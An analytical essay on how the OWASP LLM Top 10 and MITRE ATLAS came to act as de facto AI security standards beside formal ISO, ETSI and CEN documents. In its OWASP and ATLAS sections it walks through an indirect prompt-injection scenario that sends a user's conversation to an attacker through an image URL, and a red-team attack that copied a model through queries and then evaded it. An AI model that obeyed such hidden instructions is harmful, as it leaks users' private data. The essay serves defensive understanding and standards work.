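# Why OWASP and MITRE ATLAS catalogues function as de facto AI security standards

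## What the two catalogues are and what counts as a standard

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and MITRE ATLAS are public catalogues of how AI systems fail or are attacked. The OWASP list ranks ten risks in applications that use large language models (LLMs). ATLAS describes about a hundred techniques for attacking AI systems of all kinds. Every item has an identifier, and security teams, vendors, auditors and government agencies use those identifiers as a common vocabulary. No standards body has adopted either catalogue, and neither publisher can require anyone to follow its catalogue.

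### OWASP and its Top 10 lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community whose volunteers write free guides and tools for software security. The OWASP Foundation, a US nonprofit founded in 2004, leads it. In 2023 a group of these volunteers published the first Top 10 for LLM applications, which are programs that include a language model, such as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that sorts email. That group has since become the OWASP GenAI Security Project. OWASP (2025) reported that by March 2025 the project had over 600 contributing experts from more than 18 countries and nearly 8,000 active members.

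A second edition followed for 2025, and OWASP (2026) released the current one on August 3, 2026. OWASP ranked its entries by a vote among practitioners, adjusted using incident records. The table follows the ranking in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which the magazine produced in partnership with the OWASP project.

| Entry | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against the developer's intentions |
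| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private or confidential data leaks through the application |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply chain risks | Third-party models, data or components arrive corrupted |
| LLM05:2026 | Data and model poisoning | Manipulated training or reference data plants biases or backdoors |
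| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone clone the model |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | False but credible output influences a person or another program |
| LLM08:2026 | Hidden context exposure | Users get to see instructions or settings meant only for the model |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer allow poisoned results or leaks between customers |
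| LLM10:2026 | Improper output handling | Other software accepts the model's output without checking it |

The list covers the whole application, including the model and its documents, tools and permissions, so its entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks, excessive agency is a design mistake that does damage when something else goes wrong, and misinformation can occur without an attacker. The entries also interact. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page (LLM01) does limited harm if the chatbot only produces text, but a great deal if it has permission to delete files (LLM03).

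In December 2025 the OWASP project added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, and it may search, run code or send email with little supervision. One entry, ASI06, covers memory and context poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the material that an agent stores and later reads back.

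The format of an entry is easiest to see in a complete one. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the previous edition, begins with a definition and a division into direct injection, which comes in through the user's own message, and indirect injection, which comes in through outside material such as a website or a file. A list of possible consequences follows, from leaked data to commands executed in connected systems. Next come seven measures against the risk:

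- limit the model's role through its standing instructions
- specify output formats and check them with ordinary code
- filter what goes in and what comes out
- give the model the least access it needs
- require human approval for high-risk actions
- separate and label untrusted content
- run regular attack simulations

Nine short attack scenarios follow the measures, and the entry closes with further reading and the identifiers of the matching ATLAS techniques. A developer can learn a lot from this in ten minutes, but the entry sets no thresholds. For instance, it recommends restricting access to "the minimum necessary" but gives no test for whether an application has done so. Security people call this kind of text an awareness document, which is meant to teach people which risks matter and sets no requirements that a system could pass or fail.

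### Prompt injection

In one of the nine attack scenarios, a user makes an ordinary request for an AI assistant to summarise a web page. The page contains hidden instructions to put an image in the answer and write the user's conversation into the image's web address. The assistant reads these instructions with the rest of the page and follows them. When the user's software fetches the image, it sends the private conversation to the attacker's server, and the user may not notice.

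Attacks like this now affect deployed products. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection attacks (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), cites EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

The cause lies in how language models process text. Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt containing the developer's rules, u is the user's message, and d is outside data such as web pages, documents and tool results. The developer wants the model to follow s and u and to treat d only as material to work on. But all three reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and any token can influence what the model does next. Training can make a model more likely to follow s than d, and labels marking where d begins can also change the odds, but the text in d can still influence the model.

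Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own command. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes how engineers fixed this with prepared statements. The programmer writes the command in advance with placeholders, and the database treats anything in a placeholder only as data. Language models have no such placeholder. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, that every mitigation therefore "lowers probability without reaching zero". Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, admitted in the same article that the comparison with SQL injection had misled people at first. When the list began, prompt injection looked largely avoidable with enough care.

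Testing cannot close the gap either. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^k possible injections of length k. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 injections of fifty tokens. Testers can sample these selectively, since successful attacks tend to reuse a few strategies, but they cannot try them all, so a system that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against another.

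OWASP has become blunter about whether prompt injection can be prevented. The 2025 entry said it was "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention". The 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but, in practice, not solved.

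Sources disagree about the limits of the term "prompt injection." OWASP's 2025 entry includes accidents. In one of its scenarios, a company plants an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an honest applicant who polishes a résumé with a chatbot triggers it unknowingly. The entry also treats jailbreaking, which means getting a model to disregard its safety training, as a form of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis define prompt injection as an attack that only partly overlaps with jailbreaking, because a jailbreak can succeed on a model that has no developer instructions to override. Counts of prompt injections in two reports may therefore cover different kinds of events.

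### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE is a US nonprofit that runs research and development centres for the federal government. Its catalogue, Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems (ATLAS), began in 2020 as a joint effort with Microsoft and others and took its current name in 2021. MITRE copied the design from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks.

ATLAS has four kinds of content. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as gaining a first foothold or stealing data. A technique is a method of reaching that goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defensive measure, with links to the techniques it counters. A case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. Fourteen of the sixteen tactics come from ATT&CK, on the reasoning that breaking into a company is much the same whether the target is a database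 or a model. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how closely an attacker can get to a model, from sending it queries to holding a full copy. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a training company, illustrates the scheme with a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ATLAS lists one technique for building the copy ("Create Proxy AI Model") and another for fooling the original ("Evade AI Model"), so defenders can ask at which step anyone would have noticed the attack.

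MITRE (2023) says ATLAS is based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. CyberDefenders slightly overstates this when it calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems", since the attackers in its own example worked for the company they attacked. Some cases do involve criminals, including one in which attackers fooled a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority and caused losses of over $77 million. Since autumn 2025, each technique has carried a maturity label showing how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible", the first level in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

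The catalogue has grown quickly, almost entirely below the level of tactics.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | not stated | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The first row comes from MITRE's launch note (2021) and the November 2025 figures in Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE's data file (2026) for version 2026.05, dated May 27, 2026, lists 101 techniques. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), published in August by the certification company EC-Council, gives 170 because it includes sub-techniques. It is also the source for the 35 mitigations. The 101 is the figure comparable to the 84 from November 2025. These counts go out of date quickly, since *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration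 with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a move to monthly releases.

In ATLAS, prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, with separate sub-techniques for direct and indirect injection. EC-Council places it under the tactic "Execution" and lists guardrails, model guidelines and activity logging as mitigations. The OWASP entry helps a developer decide what to build differently, while the ATLAS entry helps a defender see where an injection falls in a longer attack, what probably came before it and what the attacker will try next. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* used ATLAS this way when it mapped reported incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and mitigations. OpenClaw is an agent that acts across its users' systems without constant supervision.

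### Formal standards, de facto standards, law and guidance

ISO/IEC Guide 2, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the usual reference for what counts as a standard. It defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus means general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group concerned, after a process that tries to take every party's views into account. It does not require unanimity. A document therefore becomes a formal standard because of how it was developed and approved, regardless of the quality of its contents.

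A de facto standard gets its status from use. People follow it as if it were a standard although no recognised body has adopted it as one. A law differs from both, since a state can enforce it. Guidance is official advice that binds nobody by itself. The draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that NIST (2026) opened for public comment in November is an example. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's measurement and standards agency. (The draft speaks of "SI" where older documents have "AI", because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead, as Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains.)

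Four official documents come up again and again in connection with the catalogues:

- The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance on handling the risks of AI, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.
- NIST AI 600-1 (2024) applies that framework to generative AI and describes twelve risks that such systems create or make worse.
- NIST SP 800-53 is a long catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems.
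- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against it.

Only ISO/IEC 42001 is a formal standard in the sense of Guide 2. The NIST documents come from a government agency that consults the public but makes the final decision itself. US rules still require federal agencies to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, though private companies may ignore it.

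The OWASP lists and ATLAS have no official status. OWASP describes the aim of its LLM list as identifying, documenting and raising awareness of risks, and *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a glossary entry by the vendor CyberSaint, notes that neither OWASP list is a compliance framework. Yet as early as 2023, MITRE's own leaflet quoted Microsoft, a contributor to ATLAS, calling ATLAS the "de facto Rosetta Stone" of AI security. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts both catalogues among a small set of "authoritative threat catalogs" and uses them to sort out which AI losses insurers say they will cover.

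The OWASP and MITRE ATLAS catalogues have no formal status as standards, but they came to be used as standards because so many people rely on them. Wide use does not show that they deserve this role. People may rely on a catalogue because it is accurate and complete, or because it appeared early, was free and had conveniently numbered entries.

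## How earlier lists and late formal standards left room for them

OWASP's Top 10 of web application security risks, first published in 2003, had already come to be used as a standard. In the foreword to a later edition, OWASP (2017) wrote that the original goal was to raise awareness among developers and managers, but that the list had become "the de facto application security standard". In the advice accompanying the 2021 edition, OWASP again calls the list an awareness document and admits that this "has not stopped organizations" from using it as a standard since 2003.

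The AI catalogues therefore started with an audience that knew how to use them. They also had little competition from formal standards, because the standards bodies did not finish their own AI security documents until late 2025 and 2026.

### Reputations earned elsewhere

Developers learned what an OWASP entry looks like from the web list. In 2017, its first entry was A1, injection, which includes SQL injection. Six years later, the LLM list had much the same layout, with prompt injection first as LLM01. An engineer who had spent years fixing injection flaws could immediately guess roughly what LLM01 was about.

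The web list, which volunteers wrote, gained some of its commercial force from payment industry contracts. Card companies impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) by contract on businesses that handle card data. Its early versions required developers to follow secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's, and later versions still cited the OWASP Guide as an example of good practice. The Guide is a longer manual than the Top 10, but the flaws that PCI DSS required developers to prevent, such as injection and cross-site scripting, overlapped heavily with the Top 10. A business that worked through the ten entries had therefore covered much of what its assessor would ask about.

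OWASP has tried to steer people who want a standard towards its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which contains hundreds of requirements that a tester can check one by one. The foreword to the 2017 Top 10 recommends ASVS where "a true standard is required". The 2021 edition describes the list as the "bare minimum" for coding rules, code review and penetration testing, partly because some of its risks are hard to test for. Many organisations kept using the Top 10 anyway, as a list that fits on one slide and that a manager can mostly remember.

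Readers had good reasons to trust OWASP's web list. For the 2017 edition, more than 40 organisations sent OWASP data on flaws found in over 100,000 applications and programming interfaces, and over 500 people answered a survey that settled two of the ten places. The first LLM list used OWASP's name and format, but it could not have had similar evidence behind it in August 2023, when ChatGPT was eight months old and most products built on such models were even newer.

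MITRE had its own reputation from ATT&CK, a catalogue it released in 2015 that gives each intrusion technique a number, such as T1566 for phishing. US agencies and makers of detection software adopted ATT&CK even though no standards body had approved it. When the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns the public about a hacking group, often jointly with the FBI, it typically describes what the group did and lists the ATT&CK number for each step. In 2021 CISA published a guide to assigning those numbers consistently. Software makers label their alerts with the same numbers, so a company can read an advisory and check which of the listed techniques its own tools would detect.

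ATLAS began as an attempt to extend ATT&CK's vocabulary to AI. Microsoft, MITRE and partners including IBM and Nvidia released its first version, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in October 2020. It was a grid of attacks on machine learning, with the attacker's goals across the top and the methods underneath. Its creators chose the ATT&CK layout so that security analysts could make sense of attacks they had never handled. An analyst who could read an ATT&CK number such as T1566 in a CISA advisory needed no training to read AML.T0051, the ATLAS number for prompt injection.

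ATLAS had somewhat better grounds than the LLM list for inheriting its predecessor's credibility, since readers could check its case studies. But ATT&CK describes intrusions that investigators have reconstructed many times, while the early ATLAS had 13 case studies, some of them exercises. Users trusted both ATLAS and the LLM list before the supporting evidence arrived.

### The years without a formal standard

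The next table sets the catalogues beside the official documents that might have taken their place.

| Date | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix | Catalogue |
| June 2021 | MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue |
| August 2023 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, first edition | Catalogue |
| January 2025 | UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Voluntary government code |
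| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Technical specification |
| December 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard |
| August 2026 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, third edition | Catalogue |
| October 2026 | ISO/IEC 27090 | International standard |
| January 2027 (planned) | EN 18282 | European Standard supporting the AI Act |

A company that launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 could already read OWASP's advice on prompt injection, but it would have had to wait more than two years for a European Standard on AI security and more than three for an international one.

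The European Standard came from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, one of three standards organisations that the EU recognises. It grew out of British government work. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. The standard itself, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), still refers to "the voluntary Code" in its definition of end users. ETSI issued a first version as a technical specification in April 2025, put it through a three-month approval procedure that autumn, and adopted it on December 8. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

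The code became a European Standard in less than a year, so formal standardisation need not be slow when a committee starts from a finished text. ISO and IEC took much longer. Their joint committee began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022 and published it on October 14, 2026, according to the record for ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). OWASP published three editions of the LLM list in the meantime. *AI security standard 27090*, a post on a website about ISO's security standards, attributes this kind of delay to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on something generally acceptable. That effort also gives a consensus standard its authority, so ISO cannot simply skip it.

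The third document matters most in law. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include those used in areas such as hiring, education and biometric identification. Article 15 does not spell out what engineers should do. The European Commission asked two other recognised bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the detail, and their joint AI committee is drafting EN 18282 for the cybersecurity part. (The draft has the prefix "prEN" until they approve it.)

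If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities will assume their systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies cannot get this presumption by following an OWASP list or ATLAS.

According to CEN and CENELEC's record for EN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, the draft was due to go out for comment on August 27, 2025. It went out on May 7, 2026, more than eight months late, with publication planned for January 12, 2027. To save time on AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already decided that a draft with a positive result in the comment round could skip the final vote, and that comments from that round would then wait for the next version. They described the measure as exceptional and temporary. If EN 18282 takes this route, it may be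 published with faults that commenters had already found, which would weaken one of the usual arguments for preferring a formal standard.

The EU also postponed Article 15, which was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU product rules. The delay was partly meant to ensure that companies had the necessary standards before the requirements applied, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Because the standards were late, companies that wanted advice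 in the meantime had to find it elsewhere.

But being early was not enough. ETSI had published a problem statement on securing AI by the start of 2021, soon after the threat matrix. Its 2025 standard also cites four documents from 2023, the year of the first LLM list: Google's Secure AI Framework, a guide from Germany's federal security office, a framework from the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the British-led guidelines. All of them were free and came from organisations with more resources than a group of volunteers, but none became a common scheme for labelling AI flaws.

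I expect the difference lies in how people could use them. Google's framework and the British guidelines advise an organisation on how to run its AI security. A tester who has just made a chatbot leak a customer's address needs a name for what went wrong, such as OWASP's LLM02. Among the early documents, the catalogues were the ones that gave individual failures short labels, and security staff were already using labels from the same publishers.

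### Price, copyright and participation

Price explains only part of the success of community catalogues, although people often cite it as the reason. ISO and CEN standards do cost money. DIN, the German standards body, sold the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 from €233.60 and the draft of CEN and CENELEC's AI Act standard from €149.80. But ETSI's standards are free to download, and the Estonian standards body's page for the ETSI text directs visitors to the free copy. A price of €234 would not deter a bank, though it could deter a student or the maintainer of a small open-source tool. Authors who cite a clause in a paywalled standard also cannot link readers to it.

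The two groups differ more clearly in their copyright terms. OWASP released the 2017 web list under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit OWASP and share adaptations on the same terms. ETSI's PDF is free, but its copyright notice forbids reproducing any part without written permission, or modifying the content. CEN and CENELEC reserve all rights in their draft. A training company can therefore build a course around OWASP's wording, but needs ETSI's consent to build one around ETSI's.

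The licence mainly affects the explanations around the labels, which vendors, teachers and bloggers can reprint until newcomers see them everywhere. It matters less for the labels themselves, because copyright does not normally protect something as short as "LLM01", and a tool vendor could refer to ETSI's numbered provisions just as freely. Translation is also more open. OWASP thanked in advance anyone who would translate the 2017 list, whereas a CEN standard has three official language versions and a national member must take responsibility for any other.

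Formal standards work is also open to some extent. ETSI has over 900 member organisations from more than 60 countries, including small companies and universities, according to ETSI (2026). Germany held a public enquiry on the draft AI Act standard until July 15, 2026. But commenting means finding the right national body, meeting its deadline and often dealing with a text behind a paywall. Someone who spots a mistake in an OWASP document can usually report it the same day on GitHub, a site for sharing code and text.

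### How community text reaches the committees

Standards committees base some of their work on existing text. They can grant an outside organisation liaison status, which lets it receive drafts, send experts to meetings and submit text, but not vote. The committee's working group decides whether and how to use the submitted text, and national standards bodies later comment and vote on the result.

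OWASP uses this channel through the AI Exchange, a separate project from the one that publishes the Top 10 lists. Rob van der Veer, of the consultancy Software Improvement Group, founded it in 2022. The Exchange is a guide of more than 300 pages to threats and countermeasures for every kind of AI, from language models to simple statistical systems. Over 170 selected experts write it, and others may send suggestions. The Exchange's *AI Security Overview* reports that the project contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to the draft AI Act standard through an official liaison partnership. It also says that EU member states elected van der Veer co-editor of the AI Act work. The front page of OWASP's *AI Exchange* goes further and claims that the guide "shaped" both documents.

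The Exchange probably did take part. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation that collaborates with the Exchange, also describes van der Veer as co-editor of the AI Act security standard, though in an announcement that quotes him. It is less clear how much of the Exchange's text survived. OWASP says it sent 70 pages, but the draft standard's bibliography begins on page 55, so the committee must have cut, condensed or rejected a good deal of the material.

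The draft's foreword names the committee, the working group and the Commission's request, but does not mention OWASP. The draft credits its definitions of data poisoning and model theft to ISO/IEC 27090, with changes, but names no source for its definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection. OWASP makes the same distinction between direct and indirect injection, but it was widely used in the field by 2026, so the match is weak evidence that the draft took it from OWASP.

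The Exchange has waived its copyright under the CC0 licence, which lets anyone reuse the text without attribution, so missing credit does not count against OWASP's claim either. The committees can legally paste in a paragraph and publish it under their own copyright, which leaves outsiders with almost no way to trace it back. The Exchange very probably contributed substantially to both documents, but the figure of 70 pages is OWASP's own, and "shaped" is a strong word for an influence that nobody outside the committees can measure.

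The Exchange's committee work does not establish that its guide "represents the consensus on AI security and privacy", as the project concludes. National bodies reviewed the text of ISO/IEC 27090, but not the rest of the Exchange, which its editors can change at any time. The project also has a workstream to bring its AI Act research back into the guide, so material now moves in both directions between the guide and the standards, and advice that appears in both may reflect a single opinion.

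This approval does not extend to the LLM Top 10. Both are OWASP projects with some overlap in subject matter, but the Exchange presents itself as comprehensive and describes a top 10 as "more for awareness". For auditing an application, it refers readers to a third OWASP document, the AI Security Verification Standard. A vendor who cites OWASP's work on ISO standards as proof that the LLM list is authoritative is confusing the Top 10 with the Exchange.

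### Whether formal standards are replacing the catalogues

ETSI's standard has so far given the catalogues more standing. It lists related publications at the start of each principle. The AI Exchange appears under ten of the thirteen principles, more than any other source. The British-led guidelines and a framework from the World Economic Forum and IBM appear under seven each, and the ATLAS page of mitigations appears under five. ETSI classes all these references as informative, which means they may help a reader, but a company can conform to the standard without following them.

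In practice an engineer will probably need something like it. One provision requires developers and operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but does not list the attacks. Another says that threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) should address attacks "such as" data poisoning and two methods of extracting information about training data. The introduction mentions prompt injection, but none of the numbered provisions do. Some provisions are still relevant to it, including one that limits an AI system's permissions to what its function requires, but an engineer who wants to know how an injection works, or what to try in a test, has to look elsewhere.

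ETSI's own implementation advice refers implementers to the catalogues. The reference list in its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes ATLAS and at least nineteen OWASP items, among them the LLM Top 10 and the AI Exchange. It even includes invitations to the OWASP and MITRE Slack channels. ETSI wrote the guide for the earlier specification, but the European Standard still refers to it for examples. This division of labour is sensible because a standard takes months or years to revise and can set general duties, while a catalogue changes more often and can describe the attacks.

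ISO/IEC 27090 is a more direct competitor because it is also a list of threats. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a summary by a security consultancy, it covers at least a dozen, including prompt injection. It describes each attack, its consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it in about a page. The format is close to that of an OWASP entry, but the standard also has the approval of national standards bodies. A company that already runs its security by ISO standards has a reason to prefer it.

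The standard would not cover the same ground, however. IsecT notes that it concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely disregards accidents and design flaws, such as those OWASP lists under excessive agency and misinformation. It will also become dated, because ISO will need years to replace it. Its drafters started before ChatGPT existed, and people were already calling this edition overdue when it appeared. By early December 2026 it had been on sale for less than eight weeks, too short a time to tell whether anyone is changing their labels because of it.

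EN 18282, the AI Act standard, has the best chance of displacing the catalogues, but only in part of the market. Once it is in the Official Journal, a supplier of high-risk hiring software will have a strong legal reason to organise its security file around it. A shop with a customer-service chatbot usually will not, since the Act does not generally class such chatbots as high-risk. Even the hiring supplier may find the draft thin on language models. Its main categories come from Article 15, which names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft gives each of these its own measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, but covers all threats specific to generative AI in one subsection of about a page. It also lets suppliers replace a measure that is not reasonably attainable with another, as long as they justify the choice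 in their documentation. They may well cite an OWASP entry or an ATLAS mitigation as justification.

OWASP is taking on work closer to that of the standards bodies. When it announced the 2026 list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also introduced an "Agent Control Standard" for AI agents and said it had over 30,000 members. Although the new document is called a standard, no recognised body has adopted it. OWASP has also joined NIST, the SANS Institute and others in MOSAIC, a forum whose participants agreed to coordinate their work on AI security. Van der Veer said that its job was "not to build another framework". SANS does not name MITRE, ISO or CEN among the founding participants, so the forum does not yet bring together the people who maintain the main catalogues and the people who write the formal standards.

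## Who decides what goes into each catalogue

Volunteers propose and rank the risks in OWASP's LLM list, and a few project leads turn the result into a document. MITRE's staff edit ATLAS without a vote, and companies that work with them supply much of the new material.

### From proposal to published list

Steve Wilson, who then worked for Contrast Security, contributed the first version of the LLM list, according to OWASP's project page on GitHub. A working group soon formed around it. The group had nearly 500 members, over 125 of them active, according to the introduction to the 2023 edition. In about a month they wrote up 43 possible threats, which they cut to ten over several rounds of voting. Small teams then rewrote the ten entries, and the public could comment.

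Later editions have followed roughly the same steps. Anyone can propose a change by opening an issue on GitHub, submitting edited text or joining the project's Slack channel. Before the second major version, the team also surveyed practitioners because Wilson wanted to hear about emerging risks that "may not be showing up in our data" (quoted in Malware News). When it announced the 2025 edition, OWASP said it had used brainstorming sessions, voting and feedback from people who defend LLM applications.

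It is hard to find out who votes. The OWASP GenAI Security Project credits "hundreds" of experts with contributing to the 2026 edition, and ReversingLabs writes of hundreds of practitioners weighing in, but neither gives the number of ballots or explains who could cast one. The 30,000 members that the project announced in September 2026 are its LinkedIn members, so that figure measures its audience. These accounts are consistent with a ranking by 400 specialists from many kinds of organisation or by 60 people who mostly work for security vendors, and the first would deserve more trust.

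The project leads, whom Cyber Security News names as Wilson and Rock Lambros for 2026, also have influence that a ranking vote does not touch. Somebody has to decide where one risk ends and the next begins, and several of those boundaries moved this year. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells web security scanners, lists the changes:

- "System prompt leakage" became the much wider "hidden context exposure".
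- Data and model poisoning took in attacks on fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model.
- Improper output handling fell to tenth place although its scope grew.

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by the penetration testing company Citadelo, reports that the whole document grew from 46 pages to 122. The editors and entry teams produced most of what a developer reads in those pages, and a vote on the order of ten names can hardly determine that content.

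OWASP's website gave conflicting information about the release. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, describes checking the site on August 5. One page offered the 2026 list with the date August 3, the cover gave August 4, and the project's landing page still presented the 2025 list as the latest. A week later, OWASP had changed the publication date inside the PDF to "to be determined", and the landing page still showed the old list. Someone looking for the current list that week could have found the wrong one.

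### The incident records behind the 2026 ranking

OWASP (2017) planned to fill eight of the ten places on the 2017 web list from data. The order of the LLM list was based on opinion alone until 2026.

For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built automated classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort, and the rest, about one in seven, were left out. In the final ranking, the practitioners' vote counted for about three-quarters and the incident records for about one-quarter. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

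The project leads gave the vote more weight because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of records to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. That caution seems right, since the records are weaker evidence than the word "incident" suggests. An entry in a vulnerability database documents a flaw that somebody, often a researcher, found in a product, and there may never have been a victim. A database of AI harms instead collects things that went wrong, often without an attacker. When the project adds the two together, the count for each risk depends partly on what each database's contributors were looking for.

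The classifiers also make mistakes, and neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs reports an error rate. These mistakes may not cancel out, because a program that regularly labels one risk as another moves many records from the first category to the second.

Daniel Miessler, who had led OWASP projects himself, made a more general objection to the web list years earlier. In *OWASP Top 10 Lists Are Art Not Science* (2017), he argued that vendors' datasets are badly skewed because each company finds the flaws that its business and training prepare it to find. A few volunteers then decide what the list should look like, using the data as a guide. Miessler thought the results were usually good but objected to OWASP presenting them as science. He wanted OWASP to admit that people make the list, gather more opinions, and use data on actual breaches. The 2026 method partly addresses his concerns, since it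 adds records of harm and the project leads state openly that opinion gets most of the weight.

The vote and the incident records differed sharply on two risks. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident records alone. Misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom, was near the top in the records, and it rose from ninth place in 2025 to seventh.

### Checking the arithmetic

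The simplest way to combine a vote with incident records is to average the ranks, which gives

combined rank = 0.75 × vote rank + 0.25 × incident rank,

where the lowest number wins. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, so its combined rank is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure finished second overall, and Citadelo reports that the vote and the records fully agree on it. If it was second in both, its combined rank is 2, and it should have taken first place comfortably.

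If the two rankings had agreed on a lower rank for the risk that finished second overall, that rank would have to be fourth or lower to keep it behind prompt injection. The risk that voters placed second would then need a combined rank above 4 to finish below it. This requires 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × i > 4, where i is its incident rank, so it would have to rank worse than tenth on incidents. Another of the voters' favourites would then also have missed the top ten on incidents, and none of the accounts mentions this. Averaged ranks therefore almost certainly did not produce the published order.

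Averaged scores could have. Suppose every risk gets a vote score V and an incident score I, both between 0 and 1, and the highest value of 0.75V + 0.25I wins. Prompt injection (p) then beats disclosure (d) if

V_p − V_d > (I_d − I_p) / 3.

To rank above disclosure, prompt injection needs a lead in the vote that exceeds a third of its deficit in the incident records. Suppose, with invented scores, that prompt injection gets 0.95 in the vote and 0.10 in the records, while disclosure gets 0.70 in both. Prompt injection then totals about 0.74 and disclosure 0.70. If disclosure's vote score were 0.80 instead, it would total about 0.78 and rank higher. The published order is therefore possible if voters put prompt injection far enough ahead of everything else.

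Invicti's remark that misinformation has the widest gap on the list between vote and records also points towards scores. In ranks, the gap for prompt injection is at least ten places, and misinformation could exceed that only if voters had put it twelfth or lower. In scores, misinformation could easily have the widest gap. This is a weak clue, because Invicti may have been speaking loosely. It describes disclosure as the one entry where vote and records fully agree, but later says they agree "most clearly" on excessive agency.

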